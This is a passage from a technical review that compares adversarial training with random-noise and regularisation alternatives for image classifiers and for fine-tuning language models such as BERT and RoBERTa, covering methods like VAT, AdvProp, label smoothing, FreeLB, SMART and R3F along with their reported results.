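| MNIST, 1,000 | | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST, 100 | | 6.81% | 1.36% |
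| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | | 8.41% | 6.83% |

When all the training labels were used, random perturbations provided about half of VAT's benefit. They removed 27 mistakes on MNIST, compared with VAT's 47, and 37 on CIFAR-10, compared with VAT's 86. On MNIST, random perturbations also came close to the older kind of adversarial training, which attacks the loss on the correct label. Its error rate was 0.79% with a limit on the change to each pixel and 0.71% with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length. Part of VAT's advantage over ordinary training therefore comes from enforcing consistent predictions under perturbation, whatever the perturbation's direction.

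The search mattered more when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled digits, RPT made five times as many mistakes as VAT, and the standard deviation between its runs was 1.3 points, compared with 0.03 for VAT. With 1,000 labels, the gap in error rate was only 0.31 points, less than RPT's standard deviation of 0.54. The gaps on CIFAR-10 and SVHN were 3.7 and 1.6 points, several times the standard deviations.

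Poor tuning probably does not explain the whole difference, because RPT still did worse in the MNIST experiment, where it had its own tuning. However, both methods used ε = 2 in that experiment, which was the best budget for VAT. For small ε, the penalty's strength depends on the weight times ε², so RPT's weight of 7 has the same effect as raising ε from 2 to about 5.3. At larger budgets the weight and ε are no longer interchangeable, and RPT might have done better with a search over both.

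A perturbation can improve clean accuracy even when it is visible. On CIFAR-10, the budget ε with the best validation accuracy made images barely recognisable, and higher budgets reduced accuracy.

### The same tuning budget for every method

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, reimplemented VAT and several competing methods on the same network. They gave each method, and a baseline that used only the labelled images, 1,000 trials of automated hyperparameter tuning. They then replaced the tuned settings with simpler ones that performed about as well and were mostly shared across methods.

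They did not include RPT. The most similar method in the study is the Π-Model, which passes the same image through the network twice, with different random augmentation, dropout and noise, and penalises any difference between the outputs. Mean Teacher also uses random perturbations, but it compares the output with that of a second network whose weights are a running average of the first network's past weights, which makes the target of the consistency term more stable.

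| Method | Perturbation | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | None added | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Π-Model | Random | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | Random, with an averaged target | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | Worst-case | 13.86% | 5.63% |

On CIFAR-10, VAT still led Mean Teacher by 2.0 points and the Π-Model by 2.5. On SVHN, Mean Teacher matched VAT, so random perturbations with a stable target were enough. A reader who compared VAT only with the Π-Model would have attributed its 1.6-point lead on SVHN to the adversary, but a stable target also provides that gain. When Oliver and colleagues reduced the number of SVHN labels, VAT's error rate stayed nearly constant while the Π-Model's rose, which fits the pattern in the MNIST results.

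The tuned baseline was also much stronger than some earlier ones. An earlier paper on the Π-Model had reported an improvement on CIFAR-10 from 34.85% to 12.36%, or 22 points. With equal tuning, the improvement was about 4 points, from 20.26% to 16.37%. A larger network with strong regularisation reached 13.4% using only the 4,000 labelled images and no consistency term. That is slightly better than VAT on the smaller network, though the larger network makes the comparison unfair to VAT. Pre-training the smaller network on ImageNet, which adds many more labelled images, gave 12.09%.

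Differences of one or two percentage points are also hard to establish with few labels. Oliver and colleagues calculated that measuring an error rate to within one point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 validation images. Someone with only 1,000 labels could not choose reliably between VAT and Mean Teacher by testing both methods.

### AdvProp and separate batch normalisation

VAT's largest gains came on small images with few labels. On ImageNet, with every image labelled, earlier attempts to train on adversarial examples had lowered accuracy on clean images. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) raised it with a method called AdvProp. They attributed the earlier failures to batch normalisation.

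A batch normalisation layer takes each channel of a network's activations, subtracts the mean over the current batch, and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift. During training it keeps running averages of the means and variances, which it uses after training. Xie and colleagues argued that clean and adversarial images produce different activations, so averages over a mixture of the two fit neither.

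AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of these layers, a main set and an auxiliary set. In each training step, it attacks the network through the auxiliary set to produce an adversarial copy of the batch. It then passes the clean images through the main set and the adversarial images through the auxiliary set, adds the two losses, and updates the weights. Both kinds of image share all the other layers. After training, AdvProp discards the auxiliary set.

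In the ablation, both kinds of image pass through the same set of layers. ResNets and EfficientNets are families of convolutional networks. The figures are clean accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial images, one set of layers | Adversarial images, two sets (AdvProp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

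Adversarial training raises the ResNets' accuracy only when they have two separate sets, and lowers it when they have one. Among the EfficientNets, the advantage of two sets over one shrinks from 0.9 points in the smallest network to 0.1 in B7, the largest network in this comparison. B7 keeps 0.6 of its 0.7-point gain with one set. Xie and colleagues suggest that a large network can learn features that suit both kinds of image. Using two sets mattered more for B7 on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. B7 scored 37.7% there with ordinary training, 40.4% with adversarial training using one set, and 44.7% using two.

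The strength of the attack matters too. The earlier failures used a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, while Xie and colleagues used at most 4 in their main experiments. The smallest EfficientNet reached its best accuracy, 77.6%, with a budget of 1. With a budget of 4, it reached 77.1%, below the 77.3% from ordinary training. The headline results use the budget that gave each network the highest accuracy on the same images used to measure the gain. The smaller networks gained at most 0.4 points, so this choice could account for some of the improvement.

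None of these ablations replaces the adversarial images with noisy ones while keeping the second set of normalisation layers. They test whether adversarial images need separate normalisation to help, but not whether noisy images would also help if they were normalised separately.

### Random noise with its own normalisation layers

In *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020) came closest to running the missing control. They used two sets of layers on CIFAR-10 but varied the kind of distortion that went through the auxiliary set. The main set received images mildly altered by flips, crops and Cutout, which blanks out a square patch.

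With one set of layers, a network trained on Gaussian noise reached 93.2% accuracy and one trained on adversarial noise reached 94.7%. Both reached 95.2% when the noisy images had their own set of layers and the main set also processed mildly altered images. Using random noise as a control with only one set of layers would therefore have suggested that the adversary caused the 1.5-point lead, when it actually came from how the network handled the distorted images.

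The two kinds of noise differed in size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the Gaussian noise used here, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a Euclidean length of about 11 on a CIFAR-10 image. Adversarial noise limited to 4/255 per pixel value has a length of at most 0.87. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of the noise's direction, but it shows that random noise of a suitable size can improve clean accuracy on this task as much as adversarial noise. Both also contributed little. Cutout alone gave 94.9%, and replacing the noise with RandAugment, which applies random rotations, colour changes and similar operations, gave 96.3%.

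Merchant and colleagues also took the arrangement apart, using RandAugment as the strong distortion.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| RandAugment only | 95.8% |
| Two RandAugment batches, two sets of layers | 95.8% |
| RandAugment and mildly altered images, one set | 96.1% |
| The same images, separate means and variances | 96.1% |
| The same images, separate scales and shifts as well | 96.3% |

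More than half of the gain came from the milder images. Separate means and variances, which Xie and colleagues' explanation relies on, added nothing, and the last 0.2 points required separate learned scales and shifts. This ablation did not include adversarial images, whose statistics may differ more from those of clean images. But *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites later work on adversarial images that also found that the learned scales and shifts mattered more.

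### The cost of the adversarial images

AdvProp with a five-step attack takes seven times the computation of ordinary training. Five parts go to finding the perturbations, one to training on the adversarial images and one to training on the clean ones. Mei and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 76.2% accuracy with ordinary training over 105 passes through ImageNet, and 77.0% with AdvProp using seven times the computation. When they cut AdvProp to 15 passes to equalise computation, it reached 66.8%.

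That control doesn't prove that the extra computation produced the gain, because 15 passes are too few to train the network properly. Giving ordinary training seven times as many passes would also test this, although the network might then overfit. Training with a one-step attack took three times the computation of ordinary training and gave 77.5% accuracy on clean images. This was better than the five-step attack, so the additional search didn't improve clean accuracy. The five-step attack remained better on corrupted images.

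Mei and colleagues' method, Fast AdvProp, uses a fifth of the images for a one-step attack and reuses the attack's gradients to update the weights. With the same compute as ordinary training, it reached 76.5% accuracy, a gain of 0.3 points. The gain depended on two adjustments, one to the weight of each image in the loss and one to the update speed of the normalisation layers. Without either, accuracy was 76.2%, the same as with ordinary training. Because the method reuses the gradients, the network also trains on the randomly perturbed images from which the attack starts. The 0.3-point gain therefore comes from a mixture of random and adversarial perturbations, and the comparison includes no run with random perturbations alone.

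### Vision transformers

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, do not normally use batch normalisation, so AdvProp's batch normalisation technique doesn't carry over directly. Adversarial training can still improve their clean accuracy. Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, reported a gain of 1.82 points on ImageNet for the ViT-B model. Their adversary builds each perturbation from several layers, some of which change whole square tiles of the image and others single pixels. The tiles allow larger changes without altering what the image shows.

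Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, used a much weaker version of this adversary. They learned one perturbation for the whole data set, rather than a new one for each image, and updated it with gradients that training already computes. The shared perturbation caused far fewer errors than the per-image attack, but it improved the clean accuracy of the smaller transformer they trained just as much.

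| Training of the transformer | Weak augmentation | Strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.90% | 79.85% |
| Best per-image adversary | 74.80% | 80.19% |
| Best single perturbation for all images | 74.87% | 80.28% |

Random changes to the images can evidently provide much of this gain, without a perturbation fitted to each image. Strong augmentation, which randomly distorts and blends images, raised accuracy by about seven points without an adversary. It also reduced the adversary's contribution from 1.97 points with weak augmentation to 0.44.

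The form of the perturbation mattered more than the strength of the attack. Without the tiles, the single perturbation lowered accuracy slightly at every budget that Chiang and colleagues tried. Without the loss on clean images, accuracy fell to 78.08%, well below the accuracy from ordinary training. They did not train with random tiles of the same size, so we can't tell whether the adversary's choice of colours and positions contributes anything. The adversarial runs also took at least twice as long as ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

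Training against the stronger adversary worked better on images unlike the training set. On ImageNet-Rendition, a set of drawings, cartoons and other depictions, ordinary training scored 33.65%. Training with the single perturbation that gave the best clean accuracy scored 35.45%, and training with a five-step per-image attack scored 38.63%.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tunes models on Gaussian noise and blur and calls this "adversarial training", although no adversary chooses the distortions. Models fine-tuned on stronger noise did better on new noisy images, and the same held for blur, but neither gain carried over to the other distortion. Because the measured gains are in accuracy on the kind of distortion used in training, they are not evidence that random noise improves accuracy on clean images in these models or that it can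 replace an adversary.

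## Whether regularisation can replace adversarial examples as a defence

In the image experiments on clean accuracy, random perturbations often did nearly as well as adversarial ones. Matching adversarial training on robust accuracy is harder, because the evaluation includes an adversary and random noise is far weaker than a worst-case perturbation of the same size. But a 2019 paper reported that noise combined with a simple regulariser could match adversarial training there too. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation budget, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8.

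### Label smoothing, logit squeezing and noise

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, first asked what adversarial training does to a network's logits, the scores for each class before the network converts them to probabilities. Let z_y be the logit of the correct class and z_r that of a rival. If both change linearly with the input, the smallest change per pixel that makes them equal is

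ε_L = (z_y − z_r) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_r‖₁

The numerator is the logit gap, and the denominator measures how fast an attacker can close it. Adversarial training shrank both, but the denominator much more. If the gap halves and the denominator falls to a tenth, for example, the attacker needs a perturbation five times as large. Shafahi and colleagues wondered whether shrinking the logits directly, without adversarial examples, would also shrink the denominator.

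The experiments used two techniques, label smoothing and logit squeezing, both with Gaussian noise added to the training images. Label smoothing makes the training targets less certain. With K classes and a smoothing parameter α, the target probability is 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others. At α = 0.95 with ten classes, that is 14.5% for the correct class and 9.5% for every other class. Logit squeezing keeps the usual targets and adds a penalty on the size of the logits to the loss.

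Their MNIST results include runs with only part of the recipe. The attack is 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 99.1% | 11.2% |
| Label smoothing only | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 99.2% | 78.4% |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 99.2% | 79.1% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.2% |

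Neither noise nor label smoothing achieves much alone, but together they come within 15 points of adversarial training.

On CIFAR-10 the recipe appeared to beat adversarial training. The paper's headline figure is over 73% accuracy under a transferred (black-box) attack for a network trained with label smoothing and noise, against 64% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Shafahi and colleagues computed seven-step PGD examples on a different network and then tested the label-smoothed network on them, so the attack never used the gradients of its target. Attacks tend to transfer best between similar networks, and these examples came from an adversarially trained network, so they were probably weaker against the label-smoothed one.

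The lead was much smaller under white-box attacks, which use the target's own gradients. The best network with logit squeezing scored 52.6% or 48.8% under 20-step PGD, depending on the attack's loss function, while the adversarially trained network scored 45.8% or 46.9%. The logit-squeezing network also had higher clean accuracy, at 92.7% against 87.3%. But when Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 steps on a similar network, its accuracy fell from 49.7% to 40.9%. They accept that this network is less robust than the adversarially trained one against an attack that strong.

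### When the attack fails but adversarial examples exist

PGD only finds a harmful perturbation if the gradients lead to one. Suppose an image can move along a single line, from −8 to +8, and the network misclassifies it beyond +6. If the loss also has a small peak at −2, an attack that starts at 0 may climb to −2 and stop there. The network then passes the test, although an attack that started at +5 would have found an adversarial example within the allowed range. Researchers call this gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation.

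Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, found strong signs of gradient masking in networks trained with label smoothing alone. The smoothed loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. With α = 0.9 and ten classes, the targets are 0.19 and 0.09, so the ideal logit gap is ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75, whereas in ordinary training a larger gap always lowers the loss. In their experiments, logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.08 to 0.7 with it. A narrow range doesn't protect a network by itself, since dividing every logit by 20 leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Fu and colleagues suggest that smoothing also changes the directions of the gradients, so that attacks get stuck at poor local optima, but say they did not find the underlying reason.

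They then attacked the network in several ways.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| One large step | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| 18 restarts with different target classes | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| 100 steps with automatic step sizes | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| 20 restarts from deliberately varied points | 0.15% | 49.1% |

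Under the ordinary attacks, one large step did more damage to the label-smoothed network than 20 small ones, which *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats as a possible sign of gradient masking. The stronger attacks removed nearly all of that network's apparent robustness, while the adversarially trained network lost only about two points compared with 20-step PGD.

Transferred attacks also gave the opposite result from the 2019 paper when they were computed on an ordinary network. PGD examples from that network reduced the label-smoothed network's accuracy to 8.2%, while the adversarially trained network still scored 85.2%. The choice of source network can therefore reverse the result of a black-box comparison.

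Fu and colleagues did not add Gaussian noise, so their results do not refute the full recipe of Shafahi and colleagues. Noise made a large difference on MNIST, and some of the 40.9% may be real. Shafahi and colleagues also ran a standard check for masking, in which the attack can change pixels without limit. Accuracy fell to zero, as it should. Some networks fail this check. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one unlimited attack still left a classifier of voting ballots with 16% accuracy. But passing the check only shows that the attack works at enormous budgets. The attack may still miss the worst perturbation at a budget of 8. Accuracy fell by nine points when Shafahi and colleagues ran more steps, so their 20-step attack had missed many successful perturbations.

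Label smoothing can still help adversarial training. Pang and colleagues added mild smoothing to PGD training and raised accuracy under strong attacks, including AutoAttack, by 0.5 to 1 point. Heavy smoothing may do harm. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports that smoothing with α = 0.5 lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES from 52.8% to 51.9%, without masking its gradients. TRADES is a popular form of adversarial training that trains on clean images and penalises differences between the model's predictions on clean and adversarial images.

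### The case for weight decay

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued for weight decay as an even simpler substitute. They start from a linear classifier, in which an example lies at distance d from the decision boundary, with d positive on the correct side. The margin is ‖w‖₂d, and an adversary with a Euclidean budget ε reduces it to ‖w‖₂(d − ε). Weight decay lowers ‖w‖₂, which makes the loss change more gradually but never moves an example across the boundary. The adversary moves every example a distance ε towards the wrong side. With ε = 3, an example at a distance of 2 counts as misclassified even if the boundary is in the best possible place. Galloway and colleagues conclude that too much weight decay merely underfits, while too large an ε makes training unstable.

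They tested this on the logistic regression task of Goodfellow and colleagues, telling handwritten 3s from 7s, with the same ε of 0.25. Starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, training with strong L2 weight decay cut the error rate under attack from 99% to 59%. The error rate on clean images rose from 1.6% to 4%.

Adversarial training did better against that attack, with about 96% clean accuracy and 71% under attack. The best weight decay model with similar clean accuracy used an L1 penalty and reached 57% under attack. But the adversarially trained model relied on a few pixels, as expected from the ‖w‖₁ penalty in its loss, and setting about 20 of them to white made it no better than chance. The L2 model was reasonably robust to both attacks. Galloway and colleagues regard this as the more important result, because a designer cannot know in advance how a system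 will fail.

The instability argument is less convincing. Adversarial training failed at ε = 0.5, but with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of up to 0.5 per pixel can turn every image the same shade of grey. No classifier could resist that adversary, so the failure is weak evidence of how adversarial training behaves at values of ε that leave the digits visible.

Their evidence from CIFAR-10 also supports the narrower conclusion that weight decay added to the effect of adversarial training. A four-layer network with weight decay beat the network of Mądry and colleagues at budgets above 40, and when more than about 11% of the pixel values were swapped at random, despite having 0.4% as many parameters. The larger network was better at small budgets, including the usual 8. The small network apparently also went through PGD training, so this comparison doesn't show whether weight decay can replace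 adversarial examples. Of two small networks that differed only in weight decay, the one with it was usually 3 to 6 points more accurate under 20-step PGD at budgets below 16.

A later benchmark, *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), includes something closer to a no-adversary control. All its networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.0035, seven times the value that worked best for Pang and colleagues. Under 20-step PGD, a ResNet-18 trained without an adversary scored 0.0%, and one trained with PGD scored 49.5%. This is strong evidence that weight decay is not enough for a standard network. It is not a full test of Galloway and colleagues' argument, because their analysis assumes a network without batch normalisation, and batch normalisation cancels much of the effect of shrinking the weights.

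### Penalising a curved loss

Gradient masking can also arise in adversarial training. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained networks against PGD adversaries with different numbers of steps. Robust accuracy under their strongest attack was 0.0% with one or two steps, 45.9% with four and 46.1% with sixteen. Training against the weak adversaries had produced a jagged loss surface, on which a short search fails. This also weakens another result of Shafahi and colleagues, because their adversary for that comparison took only two steps. They reported 26.0% for logit squeezing and 16.5% for adversarial training on CIFAR-100, a version of the benchmark with 100 classes.

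Qin and colleagues therefore proposed to penalise the jaggedness directly. If the loss were linear around an image, its gradient would predict the loss at every nearby point. The largest error of that prediction within the budget is

V(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

and the training loss of their local linearity regulariser is

L(x) + λV(x) + μ|δ*·∇L(x)|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the prediction is worst, and λ and μ are weights that the researcher sets. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.2, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.1 at some nearby point, and the loss there is actually 0.9. The prediction is wrong by 0.6. The total rise of 0.7 is the sum of the predicted rise and the error, and in general it can never exceed that sum. If both are small for every δ within the budget, the adversary can't raise the loss by much.

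The table compares versions of the regulariser on one wide residual network. CURE, an earlier method, penalises the curvature of the loss along a direction computed from the gradient instead of one found by a multi-step search.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, two search steps | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on V only, two search steps | 90.5% | 44.5% |
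| Penalty on V only, main comparison | 84.8% | 49.4% |
| Both penalties, ten search steps | 86.8% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial, full search | 85.1% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 45.4% |

With only two steps, searching for non-linearity produces a robust network, but searching for a high loss does not. With more steps, the penalty on V is enough to match adversarial training, and the gradient term adds 1.8 points. The gradient term mattered more on ImageNet with a budget of 4, where robust accuracy was 39.7% with adversarial training, 41.3% with the penalty on V alone and 47.0% with both terms. These figures come from 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and only the full regulariser has a clear lead over adversarial training. Training with the full regulariser also took 7 hours instead of 36, because its search needed 2 steps instead of 30. At a budget of 16, however,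 both methods scored about 6% under attack, and clean accuracy was lower with the regulariser (51.2%) than with adversarial training (64.1%).

Like the successful penalty of Roth and colleagues, this penalty replaces the adversarial loss but still searches for a worst-case point around every image. One could describe it as adversarial training with a different objective for the adversary. CURE is better evidence that regularisation can replace adversarial examples, because it comes within about three and a half points of adversarial training without a multi-step search, although it still needs the gradient at each image to choose where to smooth.

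### Early stopping and weight decay as confounds

Gaps of two or three points between defences are hard to interpret, because routine training settings can have effects of that size. Qin and colleagues tested the published network of Mądry and colleagues alongside their own reimplementation. Under the strongest attack Qin and colleagues used, the published network scored 44.5% and the reimplementation scored 48.8%, an improvement they attribute largely to the learning rate schedule. That 4.3-point improvement is nearly twice the regulariser's lead over the reimplementation.

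The length of training is one such setting. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that adversarially trained networks overfit badly. After some point, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, a PGD-trained network was 25 points more accurate under attack on its training images than on test images. Rice and colleagues recommended stopping when robust accuracy on held-out images peaks. With this early stopping, plain PGD training matched almost all later methods.

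Part of the reason is that the original comparisons did not treat both sides equally. The published code for TRADES stops after 76 passes through the data, one pass after it lowers the learning rate, while Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 passes. A reader comparing the published figures would credit the consistency term in TRADES with a gain that came partly from stopping in time. But Pang and colleagues noticed that, even without early stopping, the PGD networks of Rice and colleagues were much more robust than those of Mądry and colleagues, and they traced part of the remaining difference to weight decay. They retrained both methods on the same architecture with two common weight decay values. The figures are accuracy under AutoAttack.

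| Weight decay | Plain PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

TRADES beats plain PGD training in both rows, by 2.2 and 1.6 points. But PGD training with the higher weight decay beats TRADES with the lower one, which its inventors used. Raising the weight decay improves either method by about three points, more than switching from PGD training to TRADES does. Pang and colleagues also observed that networks with less weight decay learned faster at first and began to overfit earlier, so the two confounds are related.

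Other settings can matter as much. When Pang and colleagues raised the batch size from 128 to 512 without changing the learning rate, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 56.6% to 50.2%. Scaling the learning rate with the batch size raised accuracy to 55.5%. On a smaller network, switching from the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 points.

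The choice of attack can hide such losses. Some methods save computation during training by stopping the search for each adversarial example once it fools the network. In one test by Pang and colleagues, this raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 86.6% and barely changed accuracy under ten-step PGD, which went from 53.6% to 53.2%. But accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to 46.0%, so testing with PGD alone would have missed most of this loss.

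### Training for random perturbations

All the defences above aim at worst-case perturbations. For a camera with a noisy sensor, probabilistic robustness, or how often a classifier stays correct under random perturbations, may matter more. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on both kinds of robustness, using 222 models, ten architectures and seven datasets. They estimated probabilistic robustness by drawing 100 random perturbations for each test image.

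The simplest method aimed at random perturbations adds one to each training image. Another, CVaR, draws 20 and trains on the worst of them. The hybrid method AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it. The table gives results for ResNet-18. The C&W attack raises the logit of a wrong class relative to the correct one. The last column gives the share of uniform random perturbations of up to 31 per pixel that left the prediction unchanged, counting only images the network originally classified correctly.

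| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | C&W attack | Random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 70.5% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 33.5% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 49.5% | 49.2% | 94.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 46.5% | 47.4% | 95.5% |

Training on noise gives no protection against an adversary. CVaR seems to give some, but its accuracy falls from 33.5% under PGD to zero under the C&W attack, much as the label-smoothed network failed against stronger attacks. PGD training helps against both random and adversarial perturbations. Zhang and colleagues suggest from results like these that there may be little practical need for separate methods for random perturbations, since adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free".

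That conclusion depends on excluding the images that a network misclassifies before any perturbation. Zhang and colleagues exclude them because being consistently wrong is not a useful kind of robustness. But adversarial training makes a network misclassify many more unperturbed images, and a user of the camera would count these as errors. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives approximately the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly under uniform noise.

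| Training | Noise up to 8 | Noise up to 20 | Noise up to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

By this measure, PGD training is nine points worse than ordinary training under mild noise, and training on Gaussian noise is at least as good as PGD training in every column. PGD training does better when the noise is harsher. Under Gaussian test noise at the largest setting, it scores 76.7% by the same calculation, compared with 65.8% for training on Gaussian noise. However, Zhang and colleagues trained the Gaussian-noise networks on perturbations of at most 8 per pixel. They did not train any on noise as large as that in the harshest tests, which someone who expected such conditions would naturally do.

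Architecture also matters. A small pre-trained vision transformer was already fairly resistant to noise. Under uniform noise of up to 31, it classified about 82% of all test images correctly after ordinary training, 84% after training on uniform noise and 80% after PGD training. Under AutoAttack, it scored 0% after ordinary or uniform-noise training and 38.5% after PGD training.

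## Adversarial and random noise in language model fine-tuning

Adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy on clean images. In early experiments on text, it raised clean accuracy instead, and from 2019 researchers used it on language models largely to improve their performance on ordinary text. They applied it during fine-tuning, when a model already trained on a large body of general text is trained further on examples of a particular task. By 2020, other researchers had replaced the adversary with random noise and reported equally good results. Most of the models in these experiments are small and old by current standards.

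### Why the adversary changes embeddings

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. Swapping it for another word may change the correct label, since "not bad" and "not good" differ by one word and mean opposite things. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *FreeLB* that a word's meaning depends on its context, so it is unclear how to make swaps that keep the label correct without having people check them.

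An adversary can get around this by changing the output of the model's first layer, which converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. All later layers work with these numbers. The adversary can add a perturbation δ to the embeddings and search for the worst δ with PGD, just as it would with pixels.

The perturbed embeddings usually don't match any real word, so nobody could type them. Zhu and colleagues call this adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no edit could. But if its perturbations must be small, it may be unable to swap one word for another. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019), for example, lets each number in an embedding change by at most 0.00001, which is far too little for a swap. Training against such an adversary may smooth the model without protecting it from someone who swaps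 words.

### FreeLB and SMART

FreeLB starts from a random perturbation and improves it in K steps. Like Fast AdvProp, it reuses the gradient computations from this search to train the weights, with almost no extra computation. It averages the weight gradients over the K points before updating the weights once. With K = 3, the model trains on the random starting point and on the points after the first and second steps, so a third of its training signal comes from random noise.

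Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the larger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8.

One of their ablations suggests that the quality of the search matters. RoBERTa uses dropout during fine-tuning, which randomly disables some units, so each step of the search attacks a slightly different network if the disabled units change between steps. Keeping the same units disabled throughout the search raised the score on RTE, where the model decides whether one text follows from another, from 87.1 to 88.1, compared with 85.6 without an adversary. On CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, the score rose from 69.3 to 71.1, compared with 67.6 without an adversary. These are medians of five runs with standard deviations of about one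 point, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Zhu and colleagues link the gains to smoothness, measured by how much the loss can rise near each example, but their measurements fit this explanation poorly. On CoLA, the loss of the model trained with plain PGD could rise about 20 times as much as the ordinary model's, yet the PGD model scored higher (70.8 against 69.9). On MRPC, a paraphrase task, FreeLB cut the rise by almost two thirds but scored lower (91.2 against 91.7).

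SMART combines two penalties. The first is a consistency term like that of virtual adversarial training, with a one-step search. The second, the proximal term, involves no adversary and penalises the model when its predictions move away from those made with a running average of its earlier weights. Jiang and colleagues removed each penalty in turn from a BERT-base model. In MNLI and QNLI, as in RTE, the model must judge the relation between two texts.

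| Training | MNLI, 393,000 examples | QNLI, 108,000 | MRPC, 3,700 | RTE, 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| Proximal term only | 84.8 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 70.8 |
| Adversarial term only | 85.4 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 71.2 |
| Both | 85.6 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 71.2 |

On RTE, either the adversarial or the proximal term alone provides nearly all of the 7.7-point gain, so an experiment that removed only one of them would make that term look useless. RTE has so few examples that the model overfits easily, and either form of regularisation seems to be enough. On MNLI, which has over 150 times as many examples, the adversarial term alone provides 0.9 of the 1.1-point gain and the proximal term alone only 0.3.

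### R3F: noise in place of the search

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, kept a consistency term like SMART's but removed the search. Their method, R3F, minimises

L(θ) + λ · [ KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) ]

where L is the ordinary loss on the task, p the model's prediction from the embeddings x, q its prediction from x + z, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The noise z comes from a normal distribution or from a uniform one between −σ and σ, and λ sets the weight of the term. Suppose the model gives a review a 90% chance of being positive, and 80% after the noise. The two divergences add up to 0.1 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.08. If the review is positive, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, so at λ = 1 the two parts have similar weight. A variant called R4F also limits how much the final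 classification layer can amplify differences in its input.

R3F takes less computation than SMART or FreeLB because it needs no gradient with respect to the embeddings. Aghajanyan and colleagues count a forward pass as one unit of computation and a backward pass as two. By that measure, an ordinary update takes 3 units, R3F takes 4, and SMART with one search step takes 6. They count 12 units for FreeLB with three steps, although its published algorithm appears to need only 9.

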